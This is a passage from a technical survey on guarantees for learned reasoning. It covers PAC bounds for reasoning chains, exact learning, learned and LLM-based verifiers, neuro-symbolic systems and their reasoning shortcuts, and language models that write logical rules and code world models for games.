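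Voting helps because a single generator has to get every step right, and different generators may err at different steps. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the generators err at the same step. In their proof, Altabaa and colleagues choose, for each prompt, the step at which a randomly trained generator is most likely to err. Every generator got that step right in all the chains it trained on, so its error there is no harder to bound than in ordinary one-token learning.

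These theorems come close to an analogue of Valiant's soundness result. They bound the probability that a whole chain of text is wrong, and the number of examples they require doesn't grow with the length of the chain. But Valiant's claim that no known analogue applies to current practice still seems right. The theorems assume that one candidate reproduces every training chain exactly, that the learner finds candidates that fit their training chains perfectly, and that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. In practice, developers train language models on text by many writers who contradict one another, so a single candidate is unlikely to reproduce all of it, and users can write prompts unlike those in the training data.

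Even if these assumptions held, the theorems about text would differ from Robust Logic in two other ways. First, they count a chain as correct if it matches what the teacher would have written, so a perfect learner also repeats the teacher's mistakes. Second, they require the learner to see complete chains, so they guarantee nothing about a kind of argument that the training source rarely or never contains. Robust Logic can combine separately learned rules without any demonstration of the combined argument, as the question about Aristotle's coffee machine requires.

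### The case for exact learning

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) object to relying on average accuracy at all. They argue that every step in a deduction has to be correct, and that a well-formed problem has a definite set of correct answers wherever it comes from. They want researchers to aim for exact learning, a standard Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, under which a learner succeeds only if it is right on every possible input.

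György and colleagues' main example concerns two rules for comparing numbers. One answers yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other only if it is strictly larger. The rules give different answers only on ties, which make up about one in a million random pairs of 20-bit numbers. They prove that any learner given fewer than about 524,000 random pairs has, for at least one of the two rules, at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify that rule when it is the correct one. For 50-bit numbers, the threshold is about 563 trillion pairs. The wrong rule would still meet PAC standards, since it almost never gives a wrong answer on random pairs, but a program that relied on it would be wrong about every tie.

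A learner could happen to prefer the correct rule from the start, but standard neural networks often can't, because their training treats "yes" and "no" alike and all input positions alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns one rule into the other, so such a learner has no built-in preference for either before it sees a tie. The usual training objective can even make a correct network worse. György and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, then lost the solution through further training on next-token prediction.

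György and colleagues propose several ways forward, one of which is to choose the examples well. For a standard type of linear classifier, some set of at most 82 examples is enough to teach the 20-bit comparison exactly, but the teacher has to know both the rule and how the learner works. Another is to teach the steps of a procedure as well as its results. They trained a transformer on small logic problems with written traces that applied one rule at a time. Other researchers had earlier trained networks without such traces, and those networks were nearly perfect on problems generated in one way but failed on problems generated in another. With the traces, accuracy on the second kind reached 99.9 percent, which György and colleagues point out is still not exact.

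György and colleagues also consider the objection that current methods might gradually eliminate mistakes until the rest no longer matter in practice. They reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. Another objection is that exactness is very hard to confirm, because testing a network on every pair of 20-bit numbers would take about 1.1 trillion trials. They reply that the goal of exactness can still guide the design of learning methods.

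The argument is weaker against language models in particular than its conclusion suggests. Requiring correctness on every input would also rule out Robust Logic, whose learned rules have small error rates too. The lower bounds apply only to learners that must answer every question. A learner that may abstain could answer all pairs of unequal numbers, abstain on ties until it has seen one, and never be wrong. It would be sound but incomplete, like a safe action model.

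### Learned verifiers

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar idea for text and present it as progress toward exact learning. They train a verifier to check a chain of reasoning instead of making the chain's writer reliable. The verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and outputs yes if the latest step is a legitimate inference. It accepts a chain if it outputs yes at every step.

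In the easiest version, the verifier learns from chains in which someone has marked the first faulty step. The ordinary PAC bound applies, so with a million candidate verifiers, about 370 marked chains are enough for 95 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. But this guarantee covers only chains from the same source as the training data. In practice, when the verifier rejects a language model's chain, the model will change the faulty step and try again. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in twenty faulty chains, a model that keeps submitting new faulty chains will have one accepted after about twenty attempts on average. The feedback also changes what kind of chain the model writes, so the one-in-twenty figure may no longer hold.

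Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty chain, whoever wrote it. To learn one, they assume a gold-standard reasoner that supplies every correct solution to each training problem. The solutions form a tree, and each possible first departure from the tree becomes an example of a faulty step. With a million candidates, about 370 problems are again enough. The new problems must still come from the same source as the training problems.

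The assumptions are demanding because there must be finitely many possible steps, and the method has to list the wrong ones. With 1,000 possible steps and a single correct solution 100 steps long, the method needs nearly 100,000 faulty examples per problem. If a step can be any English sentence, the list is far too long to write. The verifier also rejects valid reasoning that is not in the gold standard.

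When a problem has many correct solutions, the learner may see only one of them, chosen at random. For this case, Balcan and colleagues keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and accept a new chain only if all the remaining candidates do. If the correct verifier is among the candidates, it is never eliminated, so the method never accepts a faulty chain. This is soundness in the classical sense, and it holds under any distribution shift. New kinds of problems can only make the verifier reject more correct chains, just as an unfamiliar situation makes a safe action model permit fewer actions.

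But this caution requires far more data, because a single overly strict candidate can block a correct chain. The number of examples needed grows with the number of candidates instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, the bound is about 277 million solutions for a verifier to accept at least 95 percent of the correct chains on 95 percent of problems. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for some classes, although classes with a suitable structure need far fewer examples. Informal text also makes it doubtful that any candidate is entirely correct, since people may disagree about whether one sentence follows from another.

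Checking can still be much easier than writing. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logic puzzles with exactly one solution. A simple program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no efficient method can find the solution to every such puzzle unless a standard conjecture about computation is false.

### Scoring the steps of a chain

All these verifiers learn from examples known to be correct. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an existing language model as the judge. Its method, ARES, divides a reasoning chain into base claims, which come with the problem, and derived claims, which the reasoning model adds. An entailment model, here a suitably prompted language model, takes premises and a claim and returns the probability that the premises entail the claim. A chain is "hard-sound" if the entailment model returns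 1 for every derived claim when given the claims before it as premises.

Few chains in ordinary language pass this test, and it can also accept steps that rest on an earlier error. Suppose a model invents a rule in step 7 and then reasons correctly from its result in step 8. A judge who reads all the earlier steps will accept step 8 because it follows from step 7. ARES avoids this by going through the chain in order and building a set of trusted premises. When the entailment model gives a claim a score of 0.8, ARES adds the claim to the set with a probability of 80 percent. Later claims can rely only on what is in the set.

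A claim's final score is its average entailment probability over all the sets of premises that could arise in this way. For example, suppose the first derived claim scores 0.8, and the second scores 0.9 if the first is in the set and 0.1 if it isn't. The second claim's final score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The number of possible sets doubles with every claim, so ARES estimates the average from N random runs. You and colleagues prove that for a chain with m derived claims,

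N ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

runs are enough for every estimated score to be within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten derived claims, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 265 runs.

This certificate covers only the error from random sampling. The theorem holds for any entailment model, including one that accepts everything. With such a model and fully trusted base claims, every step of every chain would score exactly 1, and the certificate would still be valid. Unlike Valiant's theorem, which bounds how often a conclusion is wrong about the world, this one bounds how far an estimate is from the entailment model's average score. You et al. acknowledge that a poorly calibrated entailment model makes the scores unreliable, and they assume that something else has checked the base claims.

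Tests are therefore needed to show how well ARES detects errors. You et al. compared it with seven other methods, using two small language models as judges. The table gives macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps and has a maximum of 1.

| Test set | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best other method, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best other method, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
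| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |

ARES far outperformed the other methods only on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial proofs that You and colleagues built to contain errors that carry forward. It scored at least 0.89 there on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. PRMBench and DeltaBench contain more natural chains, in which errors carry forward less often and annotators don't always mark them. On these two sets, ARES did about as well as the best alternative when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but worse with Qwen3-4B, which tended to accept whatever claim came next. The results support withholding suspect premises, but they also show that ARES can't make up for a weak judge.

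### Filtering claims with conformal methods

Conformal methods get their guarantee from answers that people have checked. A program splits each answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in, say, 99 answers and record, for each answer, the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. The program uses the 90th smallest of these 99 thresholds. If a new answer comes from the same source, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability at least 90 percent, that threshold is among the lowest 90, and the filtered answer contains no false claim.

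The conformal guarantee is about truth, as far as the people who checked the answers could establish it, and it holds however bad the confidence scores are. Bad scores only make the program delete more, possibly everything, whereas a bad judge in ARES undermines the meaning of the score itself. But the conformal guarantee needs checked answers from the same source as the new ones, while the ARES certificate makes no assumption about where a chain comes from. Like a PAC guarantee, the 90 percent is only an average over all questions.

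You et al. object that recent statistical methods, in which they include conformal work by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), focus on isolated predictions within a chain. This kind of filter might delete the claim that Sue took revenge and keep the claim that Bob left town as a result. Both may be true, but the remaining text no longer gives the reason for Bob's departure. The filter could also delete every claim that depends on a deleted one. The guarantee would still hold, because deleting more claims can't add a false one, but a single doubtful step early in a long chain could then cause the filter to delete most of the answer.

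## Experiments: rules chained over text and images

The theorems about chained rules assume that a learner can find sufficiently accurate rules, but don't show that real data contain any. In 2008, Michael and Valiant ran what was apparently the first large experiment on this question, using half a million sentences of news text. Their program had to predict a missing word from the rest of its sentence, and they tested it on 268 target words.

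The baseline used learned rules about the words near the missing word and their parts of speech, an approach that already worked well for many language tasks. Michael and Valiant then learned additional rules meant to capture common sense and chained them in two layers. They kept 200 of the 599 learned rules for the first layer. The program added these rules' predictions to each sentence as facts, which the second layer could use to predict the missing word. For example, if a sentence reports that somebody received five years in prison, a first-layer rule might add "judge" as a word that fits, and a second-layer rule might use "judge" to predict that the missing word is "court".

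Chaining raised mean accuracy from 78.65 to 80.24 percent and the F-measure, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, from 76.87 to 78.95 percent. The gain is small, removing about 7 percent of the errors, but consistent across words. Results improved for 200 of the 268 words, while only about half would have improved by chance.

The gain depended on applying the first layer in both training and testing. When Michael and Valiant applied it in only one, the results got worse. If the extra facts are present only in training, the second layer learns to rely on facts that are missing in testing. If they are present only in testing, the second layer has learned what "judge" indicates from sentences where a reporter wrote the word, but is then applied to many sentences where "judge" is only a guess. Michael later analyzed this distribution shift, which chaining itself causes.

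With both phases matched, the second layer could learn how much to rely on the first layer's predictions, including the wrong ones. This probably explains why chaining helped at accuracies of around 80 percent, where the additive bound for two rules guarantees only 60 percent.

### Neural networks that supply the facts

A program can use the words in a sentence as symbols, but an image must first be converted into symbols, a step called grounding that is usually done by a neural network. In the standard exercise, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must output their sum. A programmer supplies the rule of addition, and the training data give only the sums, so the network has to learn to recognize each digit without labels for the individual images.

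DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic, handles the network's uncertainty by considering every possible reading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for each of two images the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 5 and 0.4 to the digit 3:

| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
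| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that give the same sum:

P(sum = s) = Σ P₁(a) · P₂(b), over all digits a and b with a + b = s

The sum 8 has a probability of 0.48, so the system answers 8, even though each image is more likely to be a 5. In training, the system adjusts the network to make the correct sum more probable. If the correct sum here is 8, this example doesn't show which image is the 3, so the system has to learn that from other examples.

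Exact inference of this kind guarantees that 0.48 is the right probability if the network's probabilities are right and the two readings are independent. It also gives any answer that contradicts the rule a probability of zero, so DeepProbLog never outputs 9 as the sum of 5 and 3. But it can't correct the network's mistakes. If the network reads a 7 as a 1 with 99 percent confidence, DeepProbLog will give the wrong sum almost as high a probability. Robust Logic's additive bound is cruder, but it doesn't need the readings to be independent.

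Exact inference can require a lot of computation because there are so many possible readings. Two digits have 100, but two ten-digit numbers have 10^20. DeepProbLog therefore translates the rules into a circuit that can share work between readings. Addition suits this well because it can be done column by column with a carry of 0 or 1, which takes about 2,000 combinations for two ten-digit numbers. For rules without such a structure, the circuit may still be exponentially large. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that the general problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

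Scallop, a similar system built on the database language Datalog, can save time by keeping only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer. With k = 1, it would score 10 at 0.36 and 8 at 0.24, so it would choose 10. With k = 2, it would recover the exact result in this example, but a harder problem may have thousands of relevant readings.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. By default, the truth value of "A and B" is the product of the two truth values, and that of "A or B" is their sum minus their product. The statement that the digits are either 5 and 3 or 3 and 5 then has a truth value of 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.42, not 0.48, because the formula subtracts an overlap, as if both readings could be true at once. Logically equivalent statements can also have different truth values. For example, if A has a truth value of 0.4, "A and A" has a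 truth value of only 0.16.

Logic Tensor Networks don't have to add up all the readings, which can make them faster, but Marconato and colleagues report that their training gets stuck more easily in poor solutions. To answer, they choose the most probable symbols and then find the answer that best fits the rules, so in the example they would read 5 and 5 and answer 10. A fourth method, the Semantic Loss, uses the rules only in training, as a penalty on outputs that violate them. The trained network then answers without the rules, so it is quick, but its answers are no longer guaranteed to obey them.

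### What the frameworks cost in practice

*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) reports the time and memory that three systems used on four small tasks. The systems were DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints and can use an optimization program to find answers that satisfy them. The table gives training time per example, in milliseconds, and the memory used in training.

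| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 5.84 ms, 740 MB | 6.50 ms, 581 MB | 37.72 ms, 574 MB |
| People and where they work | 20.74 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.50 ms, 297 MB | 14.86 ms, 577 MB |
| Properties of lists of numbers | 5.54 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.95 ms, 345 MB | 77.46 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Shapes in an image | 755.13 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.17 ms, 768 MB | 81.02 ms, 1,413 MB |

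DeepProbLog trains slightly faster than Scallop on digit sums, but takes 57 times as long on the shapes task, where the difference is largest. This task asks whether an image contains a red shape above a blue circle, so the system has to consider the color and shape of every object and the relation between every pair. Each image contains only a few objects, so exact inference becomes noticeably slow well before the problems are realistic.

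Sinha and colleagues also found that connecting a network to the rules still takes a lot of manual programming in most frameworks. They favor designs like DomiKnowS, where a developer can attach training labels to any symbol. Usually, the only feedback comes from the final answer, and a network trained this way can reach the right answers with the wrong symbols.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

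The self-driving car that labeled pedestrians as red lights had learned a reasoning shortcut of this kind. A smaller example makes it possible to count the shortcuts. The XOR of two binary digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that a network learns to read digits from XOR labels alone and ends up reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True digits | Digits as read | XOR, true | XOR, as read | OR, true | OR, as read |
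|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every XOR label is correct, so more XOR data cannot expose the mistake. If a developer connects the same network to a rule that uses OR, which is 1 if at least one digit is 1, the system gets two of the four possible digit pairs wrong.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols in an example, α(g) the symbols that the network reads, and β the function that applies the rules. The number of shortcuts is the number of possible functions α with

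β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

minus one for the correct reading. The formula covers networks that always read the same true symbols in the same way.

A network that reads both XOR digits together can map each of the four true pairs to any of four pairs, so there are 4^4, or 256, possible functions. A function fits the labels if it maps each pair to one of the two pairs with the same XOR. There are 2^4, or 16, such functions. One of these is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each digit separately, it has only four ways to read 0 and 1. Two of them fit the labels, and the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. In general, when a network reads all the symbols together, each set of M combinations with the same label multiplies the number of functions that fit by M^M. For example, ten pairs of decimal digits add up to 9, so a network that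 reads both digits together can read these pairs alone in 10^10 ways and still get the sum right.

The number of shortcuts doesn't depend on whether the rules run in DeepProbLog or in Logic Tensor Networks, because both give the same answer once the network is certain of its symbols. Better inference therefore doesn't reduce it. Marconato and colleagues' overview includes a theorem that, for DeepProbLog and similar systems, if a task has no such shortcuts, any network that fits the labels as well as possible identifies every symbol in the training distribution correctly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, correct rules, and images whose symbols are unambiguous.

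The overview also describes a PAC result for finite data, which Wang and colleagues proved in 2023. It applies when one network reads each of k images separately and the rules give a different label for each symbol when all k images show that symbol. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but XOR doesn't, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. A low error rate on the labels then ensures a low error rate on the symbols, but the bound on the symbol error shrinks only in proportion to the k-th root of the label error. With two images per example, halving the permitted symbol error takes about four times as many examples.

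### How often networks learn shortcuts

A shortcut may exist without any network learning it. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), most researchers had assumed that the rules would lead networks to good symbols, and that any exceptions were artifacts of learning. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with training data that contained every possible combination of symbols. For each method, they trained models until 30 fit the labels almost perfectly, then counted how many of those had learned a shortcut.

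| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three digits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

When the models instead read each digit separately, the share fell to zero for every method on both tasks. For XOR, this result depends on the number of digits. If the same network reads each of three binary digits and swaps 0 and 1, it changes all three, which reverses the XOR label, so training rules out the swap. With two digits, the swap leaves every label correct, so training would not rule it out.

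Reading digits separately also stopped helping when the training data covered only some combinations. In one test, Marconato and colleagues used 16 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three methods' F-measures were between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits themselves.

The pattern also appeared in real driving scenes. The task was to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, based on 21 yes-or-no symbols that a network extracted from images. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the output obeys the safety rules, such as never combining "stop" with "move forward". It scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on symbols. Training on symbol labels as well raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The guarantee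 was valid in both cases, but it applies to the symbols as the network extracts them, whether or not they match the image.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned good symbols for one task but forgot them when it moved on to a second, because a shortcut gave high accuracy on both.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. For XOR, one labeled image of a 0 is enough to rule out the swap if the network reads each digit separately and reads all zeros alike. Prototypes apply this idea by having the network classify an image by its similarity to a few labeled examples. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that one such example per symbol can eliminate as many shortcuts as full labeling if each symbol's images form a separate cluster inside the network. But if a network reads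 many symbols together, labels may have to cover every combination, which means about 2.1 million combinations for 21 yes-or-no symbols.

Developers can also train the network to give a second answer that depends on the same symbols. The sum and product of two digits together determine the digits, though not their order. In the 2023 experiments, all three methods scored about zero on digits when they learned from three pairs of digits and their sums. With both sums and products, they scored between 98.3 and 99.8. Other second answers may leave the digits ambiguous. Suppose the training data contain only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, labeled with their sum and whether the first digit is larger. A network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and still get both answers right for each pair.

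Another approach needs no extra labels. It requires the network's symbols to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, so the network can't read two different digits as the same one. For XOR with both digits read together, this removes 12 of the 15 shortcuts. The three that remain, including the full swap, only rearrange the pairs. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, reconstruction alone gave no improvement. Neither labels for some of the symbols nor a penalty for using only a few of the possible symbols was reliable on its own. All three together raised the score for digits to 96.2 with DeepProbLog and 98.5 with Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 with the Semantic Loss.

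On the driving task, researchers have tried direct labels, prototypes, that penalty, and a method that infers plausible symbols from the correct action. The overview doesn't list any of them as preventing all the shortcuts.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 help developers check in advance whether a task is safe. He and Li proved in 2025, according to the overview, that a network can learn the right symbols from answers alone if and only if the constraints have a single solution. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If the constraints fall into unconnected groups, for example, a network may be able to swap symbols within one group without affecting the others. Arithmetic on a cycle also allows rotations. If the labels give only the number of hours from one clock position to another, a network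 can read every position an hour late and still get every answer right. The paper's procedure checks whether the constraints allow only the intended reading.

Symmetries don't explain every shortcut. The 12 XOR shortcuts that merge different pairs can't be undone by relabeling, and neither can the shortcut in which a network labels both pedestrians and red lights as red lights. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries account for all the alternatives to the correct reading, and how hard it is to decide this for a given set of rules.

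*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) changes how the network and the rules connect. It puts rules and constraints into a single matrix and ties each output of the network to exactly one logical symbol. In experiments on variants of the handwritten-digit task, this significantly reduced shortcuts compared with earlier methods that spread probability over several symbols. It can't help with XOR of two digits, though, because a method that learns only from XOR labels and treats 0 and 1 alike has no basis for preferring the correct reading to one that swaps the two digits.

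Developers who can't remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it by training several networks and comparing how they classify the same images. If half of the networks swap 0 and 1, all of them will predict the same XOR labels, but the two halves will classify every digit differently. Such differences show that the labels don't determine the symbols. Even if every network classifies the digits the same way, the symbols may be wrong, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

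### Language models as rule proposers

The experiments on images used rules that people had written. Inductive logic programming is the older field of learning such rules from examples. A program given facts about who is whose parent, along with some pairs who are siblings and some who aren't, might find the rule that two different people are siblings if they share a parent. The rules should imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

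*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tested whether language models could learn logical rules from examples. The model received facts and examples and wrote rules in the logic programming language Prolog. An interpreter ran the rules and returned their accuracy and the examples they got wrong, which the model used to revise them. The researchers allowed up to four rounds and kept the best result. They compared the models with Popper, a leading program for inductive logic programming, on 105 artificial data sets. The facts had meaningless names, such as p3(c65, c75), so that the models couldn't draw on knowledge of families or other familiar subjects.

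On average, the larger language models' F-measures were within about 0.25 of Popper's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models did best relative to Popper when the data contained many errors and gaps. They had the most trouble with chains, the simplest class of problems, in which each relation follows from others in a single line. Popper solved these consistently, and no language model matched it there at any noise level. Where a relation could depend on several others, the score of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Results stopped improving overall after three rounds of feedback and sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

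GPT-4o always wrote valid Prolog, so its errors were all in the logic. Models sometimes used relations that weren't in the data. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage on some problems because the researchers deleted any rule that referred to itself before scoring, and four of the seven problem classes included such rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

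Developers can get a guarantee for rules proposed by any model by testing them on fresh examples from the same source. If the model produces four sets of rules, the PAC bound applies with N = 4. A set of rules that gets all 120 fresh examples right has an error rate of at most 5 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The data sets in this test had about 30 examples each, and with 30 fresh examples the same bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 20 percent.

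## Experiments: world models learned as programs

A language model that can write Prolog rules can also write an ordinary program that computes the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Such a program is a symbolic world model, like the action models with safety theorems, but it can contain arithmetic, loops and special cases. No theorem guarantees that plans made with it will work.

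Most systems of this kind follow the same loop. The system first records transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. A language model reads the record, often along with a description of the rules, and writes a program. The system runs the program on every recorded state and action, and returns any wrong predictions to the language model, which corrects the code. Once the program reproduces the record, a planner runs it on many possible sequences of actions and chooses one that leads to the goal. If the real environment then behaves differently from the program, the system adds the new transition to the record and the language model revises the program again.

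WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) is an early example. It stores its candidate programs in a tree and samples one for the language model to improve next. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to games with opponents, chance and hidden cards.

### Board and card games

Lehrach and colleagues used ten two-player games, including four that they invented so that the language model could not have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in words and the records of five games, and wrote a program that simulates the game. A planner then chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations inside the program and concentrates on moves that have turned out well. The opponent was the same model choosing its moves directly, with the same rules and records.

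With the program, the planner beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information, and it played about as well as a planner that had the game's real code. In the five games with hidden information it won or drew level in four and lost in one, an invented card game called Hand of war. The accuracy of the programs in these five games, as the share of transitions they predicted correctly, was:

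| Game | Recorded games | New games | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

In three of the games, the programs fitted the record perfectly but made some errors on new games. Gin rummy has a scoring procedure with several stages, and 500 calls did not produce a correct program. The planner still beat Gemini at gin rummy, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini's very weak play.

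In games with hidden information, the planner also needs code that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. If the record never reveals those cards, a test can only check whether the guess would have produced the same observations. In Bargaining, the code passed all such tests on the recorded games but only 67 percent on new ones.

### Many small programs

WorldCoder looks for one program that describes everything, which becomes difficult as the environment gets more complex. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead had a language model write hundreds of short programs, each about one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. Each program i gives a probability pᵢ to every possible next value of, say, an object's velocity, and the system multiplies these probabilities:

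p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ · p₂(next value)^θ₂ · …

The system fits the weights θ to the recorded transitions. Suppose one program gives a ball a 0.9 probability of bouncing and another gives it 0.3. With both weights at 1, bouncing scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and not bouncing scores 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the combined probability of a bounce is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79. If the second program is usually wrong about the recorded transitions, its weight falls toward zero, the combined probability approaches 0.9, and the system eventually deletes that program.

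Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with more objects or a new map. The system received a demonstration of less than a minute for each original game and then played for at most 3,000 steps. They compared it with other methods, including PPO, a standard way to train a neural network to act by trial and error. In Pong the score is the point difference at the end of a game, and in Montezuma's Revenge it is above zero only if the player gets a key.

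| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

With little data, the programs did best in every game. The neural network overtook PoE-World at Pong after somewhat more than a million steps and ended clearly ahead. But the network never got the key in Montezuma's Revenge, where random exploration almost never earns a reward. Training a network inside the learned programs first reduced the number of real steps it needed to beat random play at Pong from a million to 200,000.

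None of the competing methods in the table is a neural world model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention one, Diamond, that still predicted players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, their own programs predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31 percent of random test frames, and the planner reached the key in five of nine attempts. The programs also relied on an object detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game, so a person did part of the grounding.

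*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. Its system, OneLife, has a single run to learn the rules of a survival game where zombies move at random and the player can die, and it is given no goal or reward. A language model, instructed to discover as many mechanics as possible, explores the game and then writes a small law with a precondition and an effect for each observed change. A law about zombies, for example, makes no prediction about the player's inventory, so the system adjusts that law's weight only on transitions where it applies.

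To test the learned laws, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with impossible ones, for a total of 7 to 11 states. OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7 percent of cases. PoE-World's weight-fitting method reached 10.8 percent with the same exploration and candidate laws, and random guessing reached 8.5 percent. OneLife ranked the true state higher on average than PoE-World in 16 of 23 game scenarios. WorldCoder, which assumes nothing happens by chance, never ranked the true state first.

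Even in the best of these results, the world model picks the wrong state four times out of five. The laws were still good enough to compare plans in three tasks, such as whether to fight zombies immediately or make a sword first. Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad one for each task, and OneLife's simulation ranked the good plan higher all three times. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and choosing between two given plans is much easier than finding a good one. The experiments include no neural world model, so they don't show whether a network could have learned as much from one run.

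### Running rules and predicting each step

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with step-by-step prediction. A language model with 7 billion parameters read descriptions of three small worlds, such as a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. From each description, it either wrote a program once or predicted every next state itself. The programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while the step-by-step predictions completed none without an error. The first error came after 1.4 steps on average in the software world and after 11.2 in a world about sharing an orchard.

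The experiments also tested a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions for comparison. On states far outside the usual range, the program for the software world was always right, the language model was right 40 percent of the time, and the network was never right. The program computed about 15,000 steps per second, whereas the language model needed about three seconds per step.

Schwoebel and colleagues explain the failures of step-by-step prediction with the same compounding-error calculation that LeCun applies to language models. In a program, a faulty line gives the wrong result every time a run reaches it, but a run that reaches no faulty line is exact, however long it lasts. The risk of error therefore depends on which states a plan visits rather than how many steps it has.

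The comparison favored the programs because someone had already written down the complete rules. The language model was also small enough to run on a laptop, so the result is weak evidence of how far current models could predict without an error.

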